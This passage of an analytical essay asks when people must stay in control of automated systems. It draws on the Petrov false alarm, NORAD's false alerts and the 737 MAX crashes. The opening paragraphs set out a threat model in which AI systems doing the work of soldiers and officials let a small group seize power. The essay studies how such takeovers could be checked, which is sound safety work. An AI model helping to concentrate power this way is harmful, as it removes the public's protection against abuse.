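In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to AI. They warn that if AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without needing many people to cooperate. A person's value here is that they can refuse an order, not that they can catch the machine's errors, since the harm could come from a machine carrying out the order perfectly.

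People also obey orders to harm others. In an experiment the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. The professionals who put their company's interests ahead of fairness were under much less pressure.

However, refusal can be a useful check even if most people obey. If each person has a 65% chance of obeying, as in Milgram's experiment, a plan that needs one person will probably go ahead, but the chance that ten people deciding independently will all obey is about 1%. In practice, people copy each other and leaders pick loyal subordinates, so the true chance could be much higher. Leaders can also replace those who refuse. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his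 superiors removed him and the army went in anyway.

Smaller refusals happen in ordinary offices. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States, including officers who calculate defendants' risk scores. Some officers overrode or quietly altered scores that offended their sense of duty or morality. One objected to official ideas of what counts as a job, and cared only whether a defendant actually worked 20 hours a week, not whether they paid tax on the income. Such discretion can protect people from a harsh rule, but it can also harm them out of public view. Officers in one area suspected that jail staff, to avoid arranging interviews, falsely reported that defendants had declined them. A public defender told Riley that courts could hold a missing interview against the defendant.

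Designers could also build machines that refuse some orders, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. This would help only if the person giving the orders couldn't remove the restriction. A government might be able to remove it from 10,000 drones overnight by changing their software, much faster than it could retrain as many soldiers.

Requiring a person to approve a machine's actions preserves little of this check if there is only one approver. Suppose an army replaces 100 soldiers with drones and keeps one officer to authorise their use. One officer might be enough to catch misidentified targets, but a leader planning a coup now needs only one obedient officer instead of 100 obedient soldiers. To preserve the power to refuse, an organisation would have to divide control among several people whom no single leader can quickly replace.

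## Was Petrov right for reasons that generalise?

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received warnings from a satellite system, correctly told his superiors that one warning was false. He had no missiles to launch, although people often describe him as having refused to start a nuclear war. Before basing a rule on his example, we need to know whether the same reasons would lead other officers to the right judgement.

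### The alarm

Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a control station near Moscow for the Soviet Union's Oko satellites. The satellites used infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American bases. They viewed those bases from the side, along the edge of the Earth, so that a missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below.

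Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct what probably went wrong. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds over Montana, above most of the air that would have absorbed the sunlight, could then have reflected it towards the satellite. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported one launch, then more, until it had reported five. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, adds that the software couldn't properly handle reflected sunlight.

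In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that a siren howled, a red screen showed the word "launch", and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". After the system reported more launches, the message changed to "missile strike". The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* counts five launches after the first, or six in total, but most accounts give a total of five.

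### What Petrov reported

Accounts conflict over whether Petrov told anyone about the warning. WGBH carried an obituary saying he didn't send it to his superiors. The BBC article says so too, but later describes him calling army headquarters to report a malfunction. Petrov also described such a call in other interviews, so he probably made it.

Petrov's superiors would have learned of the alarm even if he had said nothing. David Hoffman of the Washington Post, whose interview with Petrov is the basis of many later accounts, reported that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Petrov added his opinion that the alarm was false, which he reached less than five minutes after it began, according to the summary of Hoffman's reporting printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001).

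It is also unclear whether giving that opinion was part of his job. Forden and colleagues write that his station had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, says the duty officer only had to pass an alarm on, and a higher centre would check it against other data. The same account notes that Petrov once described a red button at his post that wasn't wired to anything, while a retired general denies there was any button, so Petrov couldn't launch a missile in either version.

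Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, reports Podvig's view that the alarm would next have passed through the air defence forces and the general staff to the national leadership. The leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig believes they would have given the launch order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, says in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* that they would have waited for radar to confirm the attack.

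These are experts' judgements about an untested system, and Podvig and his co-authors had called the launch arrangements of the time unclear. Still, the judgements suggest that Petrov was one of several safeguards, and that an error at his post would probably not have led to war.

### His reasons, and his doubts

Petrov gave three main reasons for thinking the alarm was false:

- An American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, quotes his later explanation that nobody begins a war "with only five missiles".
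- The satellite system was new, and he knew it had flaws.
- Ground radar showed no missiles.

He also told the BBC that staff watching through a separate channel had seen nothing. PIR Center points out that his interviews differ on this too. In some he said the lack of confirmation from these operators helped him decide, while in others he said he wasn't allowed to use what they told him.

The radar evidence was much weaker than it sounds. Soviet radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which would give leaders about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were supposed to give about 30. Radar would therefore have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack, and Petrov decided within five.

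Petrov was not sure the alarm was false. He put the odds at 50-50 in interviews with the BBC and the Associated Press. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, he said he was "not even close to 100 percent" certain, although he had reported a false alarm in a firm voice.

### Working out the odds

We can use Bayes' rule to see how much each reason should have counted:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence in an attack / chance of the evidence in a false alarm)

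All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that on any night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a serious false alarm from this new system was 1 in 1,000. If the satellites would almost certainly detect a real attack, the odds of attack once the siren sounded were about 1 to 100.

| Evidence | Chance in a real attack | Chance in a false alarm | Odds of attack afterwards |
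|---|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | 2% | 40% | 1 to 2,000 |
| Operators see nothing | 50% | 100% | 1 to 4,000 |
| Radar shows nothing yet | 100% | 100% | 1 to 4,000 |

The number of missiles divides the odds by 20, while the blank radar leaves them unchanged. The starting odds already account for the system's newness. If a mature system would have had a serious false alarm only once in 10,000 nights, the starting odds would have been 1 to 10, so newness divides the odds by 10. On these numbers, the five missiles were Petrov's best reason. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) reports that he also considered them his main reason.

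But an attack was already unlikely before he counted the missiles, because alarms for very rare events are mostly false. The count would have mattered more in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that night had been 1 in 1,000, the odds that the alarm was real would have been even before the count, and the count alone would have reduced them to 1 to 20.

September 1983 was tenser than an ordinary month but was not a crisis of that kind. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. But *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study of the period, notes that the superpowers were not in any crisis likely to become a full-scale nuclear war.

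Petrov's 50-50 estimate is hard to reconcile with any of this. To reach even odds after the evidence in the table, he would have had to start at 40 to 1 in favour of an attack. Perhaps he gave the computer's "highest" rating too much weight, or perhaps by 50-50 he just meant that he didn't know. If he thought an attack was as likely as not, reporting a "false alarm" was risky. His superiors would have learned more from "five launches, no confirmation, probably a fault, wait for radar".

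### What an official could have known

The table applies the decision features to that night, and asks what an official could have known when the satellites entered service in 1982.

| Feature | On the night | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Private or background knowledge | Petrov knew how a first strike was supposed to look, and that the system had flaws | Yes, though not whether a given officer would use it |
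| Novelty to the machine | The software met reflections it couldn't handle | Partly; designers knew that sunlight was a hazard |
| False-alarm rate | Almost any alarm was likely to be false | Yes, roughly |
| Time | Under 5 minutes for Petrov; about 15 more before impact if leaders waited for radar | Yes |
| Reversibility | Nobody could recall a launched missile, but radar could correct a mistaken "false alarm" | Yes, if the radars worked |
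| Values | Petrov judged whether the data were reliable; leaders would have judged whether to retaliate | Yes |

Petrov's most useful knowledge could have been programmed into the computer. Soviet officers learned to expect a massive attack, so the designers could have made the computer lower its reliability rating when it detected only a few launches, such as the five it reported. Petrov had an advantage because nobody had done this.

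Petrov also had good reason to distrust the warning system. Podvig records that only 7 of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The designers had planned for several satellites to watch the same bases at once, partly because direct sunlight or reflections from clouds could blind one of them. They knew this kind of failure could happen, though they hadn't foreseen the exact alignment that night.

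Sources disagree about how far the authorities relied on the system. Podvig says it began combat duty in 1982. A retired general quoted by PIR Center says it was still on trial in 1983 and not yet connected to the system for controlling the missiles. If the general is right, someone had already recognised that the satellites were too new to trust, and had limited the harm they could do.

Values mattered less to Petrov's decision than the films and awards suggest. He told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about whether he would start a third world war, because he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

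### When the screens showed thousands

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed an all-out Soviet attack because a simulated attack had somehow entered the live computer system at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of how the news reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski first got a call reporting about 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

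Petrov's best reason would have failed here. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display looked like a full attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Suppose such a display would appear in 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. Seeing it would then multiply the odds of an attack by 18. This would raise the probability of an attack to about 15% if the odds were 1 to 100 beforehand, or to about 95% if they were even, as in a crisis.

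Officials found the mistake by checking other evidence. Forden and colleagues say the raw satellite data showed no launches. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Even so, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused two more false alarms. NORAD's computer constantly sent messages to other command posts giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally zero. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe what followed on 3 June. Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The staff had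 three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers didn't follow any pattern that an attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Like Petrov, they asked whether the signal looked like a real attack. They could also check it against the sensor data, which appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, and against what colleagues elsewhere were seeing. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two to three minutes.

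The episode seems to show more than the lack of an obvious check, though a program could have compared the computer's message with the sensor data. After 3 June, engineers modified the software to catch a repeat of the same error. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the error returned on 6 June and the fix failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines again, and people again worked out that the warning was false.

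Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, is less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, he argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or political tensions had been higher. In his view, officials blamed cheap chips and misplaced tapes for problems that lay in how they had designed the command system.

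### A perfect record that proves little

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so every officer who has called a warning of one false has been right. A policy of calling every warning false would have the same perfect record.

Each false alarm that an officer rejects is evidence about d, the share of errors corrected, but only a real attack could provide evidence about f, the share of correct outputs spoiled. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences called between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. None of the threats was an attack, so even this much larger record can't show whether the staff would have believed a real warning.

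The senators noted that the staff had dealt well with the false data but seemed confused afterwards, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

Petrov's fame makes the evidence even less representative. We know about him because his former commander, Yury Votintsev, spoke publicly about the incident after the Soviet Union collapsed. An officer who passed on a false alarm that someone else later rejected would be much less likely to become famous. Podvig says that false alarms were relatively common, but without records of how other officers responded, we can't tell whether Petrov's response was typical.

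Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. This is his guess about his colleagues, but if he was right, it weakens the case for a rule based on his example. Such a rule could require an officer at the console, but the outcome would still depend on which officer was on duty.

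How much that matters depends on the people further up. Suppose half of all duty officers would have confirmed the alarm, and each of three higher levels had an independent 90% chance of recognising it as false. The chance that everyone would have believed it is then 1 in 2,000. But an officer's confirmation might make the people above less sceptical. If it lowered their chance of catching the error to 50% each, the chance that everyone would have believed the alarm rises to 1 in 16. Several reviewers provide much less protection if each relies on the one before.

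### If the missiles had been real

If the attack had been real, Petrov's report might have deprived Soviet leaders of most of the extra 15 minutes that the satellites were built to provide. If Podvig is right that the leaders planned to strike back only after being hit, they would have lost time to prepare but could still have retaliated. With the same delay, a country that planned to launch before the missiles landed could have lost much of its arsenal on the ground.

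Some warnings leave no time to wait for confirmation. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a false report, in October 1979, of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. If the missile had been real, an officer who routinely waited 15 minutes for confirmation would have acted too late.

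A small attack can also make military sense. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a single rocket rising off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Forden and colleagues explain that its path would have suited a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, intended to blind Russia's radars before a much larger attack. Someone who had learned from Petrov that nobody starts a war with a few missiles would have dismissed the signal that worried the Russians, and an enemy who knew that officers reasoned this way could exploit it.

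### A second pair of sensors

In 1995, Russia had better evidence to go on than the number of rockets. Its satellites were watching US missile fields and could show that nothing had been launched from them. They didn't cover the oceans, so they couldn't rule out more missiles from submarines. Forden and colleagues think this gap may be why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes before ending the alert.

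The Soviet Union began adding this kind of evidence soon after Petrov's alarm. In 1984 it placed a warning satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic to view the American bases from a second angle. Sunlight that dazzled one satellite would be very unlikely to dazzle the other at the same time.

Suppose this second satellite would miss 5% of real attacks and share 1% of the first one's false alarms. If it showed nothing, the odds of an attack would fall by a factor of about 20, as much as when Petrov counted only five missiles. If it also reported launches, the odds would rise by a factor of 95, from 1:100 to nearly even. So a second satellite could have provided evidence about as strong as Petrov's best reason, whoever was on duty. It could also have given an officer grounds to believe a real warning, which a general suspicion of the machine can't.

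Software could use this evidence by raising an alarm only when both satellites detected a launch. But Oko satellites often broke down. If the second one was out of order 30% of the time, that rule would miss at least 30% of real attacks. A person, or a better program, would need to know whether the second satellite was working before treating the lack of a second detection as evidence against an attack.

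The second source also has to stay separate from the first until it reaches the person who uses it. In 1979 and 1980, the United States had satellites and radars that worked on different physical principles, but they didn't prevent the false alarms because the errors arose in the computers that handled the data. On 3 June 1980, officers could reject the false numbers quickly because they could also see the sensor readings, which hadn't passed through the faulty chip.

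## What do the 737 MAX crashes show about relying on people?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had the means to override the system, and Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that they would do so at once.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift. Regulators don't allow an airliner's controls to become lighter as it approaches a stall.

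Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety investigators, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. MCAS worked as follows:

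1. It became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported a high angle of attack.
2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds.
3. When the reported angle fell, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. If the pilots used their trim switches, it stopped. But if the reported angle was still high five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again.

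Boeing assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back into balance each time. If they trimmed only part of the way, the next input started with the aircraft already nose-heavy. Lion Air 610's stabiliser was at 5.4 on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down and each unit is one degree, so slightly more than two full inputs would move it to the limit if nobody corrected them.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Two flight computers ran MCAS on alternate flights, each reading the sensor on its own side. The left computer always ran it on the first flight after the aircraft powered up. Lion Air 610 was the aircraft's first flight of the day, and its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

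MCAS also weakened an older way for pilots to override automatic trim. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that function whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still use the trim switches, or disconnect the motor with two cutout switches and trim by turning a wheel by hand.

### Three flights

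| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | Up to 59° higher |
| People in the cockpit | Two pilots and an off-duty pilot | Two pilots | Two pilots |
| Cutout switches | Used after nearly four minutes | Not used | Used early, then apparently reversed |
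| Result | Landed safely | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

Lion Air 43 and 610 were consecutive flights by the same aircraft. On flight 43, the earlier one, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain compared the displays, found that his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer. When the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold, the captain concluded that the stabiliser was moving by itself and disconnected its motor. He later reconnected the motor, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again for the rest of the flight.

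The off-duty pilot, a first officer qualified on the MAX, was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat. The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019) reported that this pilot told the crew to cut power to the motor. KNKT says the off-duty pilot warned that the aircraft was diving, and credits the captain with using the switches. In both accounts, the crew had help from someone who could watch the flight while they were busy with the instruments and checklists. The captain also knew from an engineer that the left angle-of-attack sensor had just been replaced.

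In the maintenance log, the captain recorded the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the moving stabiliser. The cutout switches were back in their normal position, so the engineers worked on the symptoms in the log. The next crew took off with the same faulty sensor and no record of what had saved the previous flight. The captain's safety report did mention that the trim system was running in the wrong direction, but the airline's safety department didn't process it until office hours, after the next flight had crashed. As at Three Mile Island, people had already learned how to deal with the fault, but the lesson didn't reach the operators who faced it next.

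On Lion Air 610, MCAS first pushed the nose down when the crew retracted the flaps. They soon extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for about two minutes. After they retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up while the first officer looked for and then read a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

The captain then handed over control without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. In the last minute of the recording, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. MCAS also ran the trim motor at the faster of its two speeds, while the pilots' switches ran it at the slower one when the flaps were up. The first officer was eventually pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and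 only for a short time.

MCAS could repeat its erroneous input every few seconds, so the pilots had to keep countering it until they disconnected the system. Countering any one input was well within the captain's ability, as he had shown about 20 times in a row. But if a crew has a 98% chance of countering each input well enough, its chance of doing so 25 times in a row is only about 60%.

On Ethiopian 302, the captain only partly reversed the first MCAS input. He fully reversed the second, but the aircraft was still out of balance. The crew then used the cutout switches, well under a minute after MCAS first acted. They were much faster than the crew of Lion Air 43, but the switches disconnected the stabiliser motor, which also disabled their electric trim switches. They tried to trim by hand but found it wasn't working. The engines were still at take-off power, and the high speed increased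 the force of the air on the stabiliser, which made the trim wheel harder to turn.

About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The crew had identified the right switches, but to recover they needed to bring the aircraft back into balance before using them.

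### How Boeing counted the pilots

Manufacturers classify each possible failure by its likely effect, and the class determines how often regulators will allow it to happen.

| Class | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS input in normal flight as major, a rating that depended on how it expected pilots to respond. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the ordinary controls, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow any procedure they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance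 from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

Assuming a competent pilot therefore raised the acceptable failure rate 100-fold. It also meant that Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses that regulators require only for hazardous or catastrophic failures. KNKT argues that these analyses could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

KNKT also estimates the sensor's failure rate. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 250 MAX aircraft, each with two sensors, had flown some 500,000 hours in total with one sensor failure. That is one failure per million sensor hours, which is acceptable for a failure classed as major but ten times too frequent for one classed as hazardous. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single failure. The wider 737 fleet had 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly caused by sensor faults, in more than 240 million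 flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours.

Even the lower rate would be 100 times too high if a sensor fault would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots intervened. To bring losses down to one in a billion hours, pilots would have to recover from 99% of these faults. FAA guidance also says that no single failure should prevent a safe landing, however unlikely.

Crews recovered on one of the three known flights. With a 99% chance of recovery on each flight, the probability of losing at least two of the three would have been about 1 in 3,400. The three flights aren't a fair sample, because two involved the same sensor and other crews might have recovered without anyone recording the cause. But they are hard to reconcile with such a high success rate.

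### Tests without the alarms

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement in a real aircraft. A false reading would also have set off the stick shaker and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed.

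The tests therefore showed whether pilots could deal with a moving stabiliser when little else was wrong. On the real flights, the crews had been dealing with other alarms since take-off, before MCAS activated. The most prominent alarms suggested a stall or unreliable airspeed, not a runaway stabiliser.

Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. At first it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, but in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether pilots tested the full increase. It includes Boeing's account that pilots evaluated the larger input in a simulator and rated it minor, but KNKT wrote in its own analysis that nobody simulated the full 2.5 degrees.

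Engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. They concluded that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because they assumed the flight crew would fully correct each input before the next.

### Three seconds to react

According to KNKT, Boeing followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. The pilots on both Lion Air flights initially did so, pulling back on the column within two or three seconds of the first MCAS input.

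But pulling back didn't relieve the force on the column or stop MCAS. The captain of Lion Air 610 began to use electric trim only 10 seconds into the first MCAS input and 8 seconds into the second. The crew of Lion Air 43 needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem, about 73 times the assumed three-second reaction time. It was reasonable to expect a pilot to do something within three seconds, but doing enough to counter MCAS took much longer.

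The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure could cause, both on the MAX and on other airliners. It also called for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for systems that tell a crew which action is most urgent.

According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report's criticism applies however well those pilots performed, because an assessment that relies on people has to allow for how they will actually respond.

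### What the decision features predicted

An engineer could have scored most of the decision features before the MAX carried a passenger.

| Feature | In these flights | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Pilots could compare the left and right displays, but Lion Air's pilots had not been told about MCAS | Yes |
| Novelty | MCAS couldn't recognise a false reading, and the crews had not practised for this combination of alarms and trimming | Yes |
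| Base rate of error | Sensor faults were rare, but false readings may have caused a large share of MCAS activations in airline service | Roughly |
| Time | Pilots had minutes to diagnose the fault but only seconds to counter each input | Partly; realistic simulator tests would have helped |
| Reversibility | Pilots could easily undo an early input, but not a large imbalance at high speed | Yes |
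| Dependence on values | Everyone wanted the aircraft to keep flying | Yes |

MCAS was meant for steep, slow or sharply turning flight, which airline passengers almost never experience. Because these conditions are so rare, many of its activations could be false even though the sensors seldom failed, as with missile warnings.

Lion Air 610 also shows that the time ratio (the time available divided by the time needed) can overstate a crew's chances. The crew had more than nine minutes between the first MCAS input and the crash, and the crew on the plane's previous flight had diagnosed the fault in under four, so the ratio was about 2.5. But the earlier crew had an extra pilot, and Lion Air 610's captain spent much of his time countering the inputs, which left less for diagnosis.

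In the net-benefit formula, W, the loss from a wrong override, was small because switching MCAS off unnecessarily would usually have done little harm. L, the loss from an uncorrected error, could be the lives of everyone on board. These are excellent reasons to give pilots an override, but they don't show how large d was, the share of errors that pilots would correct. The novelty of the situation and the competing alarms suggested that d might be low. Boeing was right to let pilots disconnect the motor, but it should not have relied on them to do so without testing them under realistic conditions.

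### More information for pilots

Many people concluded that Boeing should have trusted pilots with more information and control. Before the first crash, the flight manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The MAX was also supposed to display a warning when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only if an airline had bought an optional display, which about 20% had done. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it didn't affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

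The warning might have prevented the Lion Air crash without any pilot having to diagnose the fault in the air. KNKT thinks the crew of Lion Air 43 would probably have logged the warning, and that the matching maintenance procedure would have led engineers to the misaligned sensor that night.

The Ethiopian 302 crash is evidence that information alone may not be enough. The NTSB says Boeing had sent information on MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that regulators ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions but not formal training. The crew found the cutout switches, so the information may well have helped them, but it didn't give them practice at restoring the trim before using the switches.

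### Better training

Another view is that well-trained crews should have saved both aircraft. On Lion Air 610, the first officer couldn't recall the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and took minutes to find the checklist. His training records showed earlier difficulty handling the aircraft. The captain didn't divide the work clearly or describe the trim problem when he handed over control. Both men had flown more than 5,000 hours, so a simple minimum-hours rule would not have excluded them.

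Investigators disagree about why Ethiopian 302 crashed. Ethiopia's final report attributes the crash to repeated MCAS inputs caused by false sensor data, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB accepts that MCAS pushed the nose down, but told the Ethiopian investigators that the crew could have recovered the plane by following existing procedures. They also disagree about the sensor, which the NTSB thinks a bird probably struck.

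The NTSB may be right that recovery was possible, and the crew of Lion Air 43 did recover. But a manufacturer has to design for the range of crews that will fly its aircraft, including on their bad days. The result in Petrov's case may also have depended on who was on duty.

More than one cause can be to blame for a crash. Nurcahyo Utomo, an Indonesian investigator, said that nine things contributed to the Lion Air crash and that it might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, according to Malaysiakini.

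### Limits on the automation

The best evidence for changing the automation comes from older aircraft. KNKT lists 29 flights between 2001 and 2018 in which the stick shaker activated on a Boeing aircraft other than the MAX. The crews returned to the airport on 21 of these flights, diverted on 3 and continued on 4, and the records don't show what the remaining crew decided. These pilots also faced an alarming and often false warning, but their aircraft had no MCAS to act on it.

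The causes and circumstances varied, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that ordinary crews can manage a false stall warning reasonably well when they don't also have to fight a moving stabiliser. The MAX already carried two sensors, and comparing their readings would have removed the need to fight the stabiliser.

Boeing's redesign does this. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground, with these changes:

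- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It can't move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to counter it by pulling on the column.
- The sensor-disagreement warning works on every MAX.
- Pilots must train in a simulator, including for a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by up to 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the redesigned MCAS would not have acted on any of the three flights. If both sensors failed in the same way, the comparison could miss the fault. The pilots would still be the last safeguard, but the limits on how often and how forcefully MCAS can act would leave them with a much smaller, manageable problem.

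### The rules after the crashes

In December 2020, the US Congress told the FAA to require that assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews decide what to do first.

The MAX 7 and MAX 10, two later versions, did not have such a system. Congress exempted them in December 2022 but required further safety improvements, including an additional calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to add these to MAX aircraft already in service. Boeing said in 2025 that it expected certification in 2026, which would put the deadline in 2029.

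The FAA also revised its general rules on safety assessments, effective September 2024. New rules normally apply only to designs that manufacturers submit after the rules take effect, so in 2026 most airliners in service still depend on assessments made under the earlier rules, which allowed the assumptions that the NTSB criticised.

### Qantas 72

Comparing sensors can fail too. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to false angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

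The other two units were working normally, and the computers had software to reject bad data. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that the software couldn't handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, and Airbus later redesigned the software.

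The Qantas crew also faced a stream of mostly false warnings, but they brought the aircraft under control and landed at Learmonth with everyone alive. Their task was easier than the MAX crews' task. FlightGlobal reports that the computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, and a milder one followed nearly three minutes later. The pilots didn't have to find the right switch to stop it, and they had several miles of height to recover.

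The pilots may have prevented a much worse accident. But the first command threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling before any pilot could have stopped it. Only better software or a fastened seat belt could have prevented those injuries.

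## Can these features define where people must stay?

Decision features can show where a person might help, but they rarely determine whether a person must stay involved. For example, when a decision can't be reversed, a missed error does more harm, but people are no more likely to catch it. A human-retention rule, which forbids removing people from a class of decisions, therefore needs evidence about how people perform as well as a list of features. It must also specify what happens when that evidence is missing.

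### Five candidate rules

A lawmaker or manager could choose among these rules, or combine them:

- Approval rule: a person must approve every operation before it takes effect.
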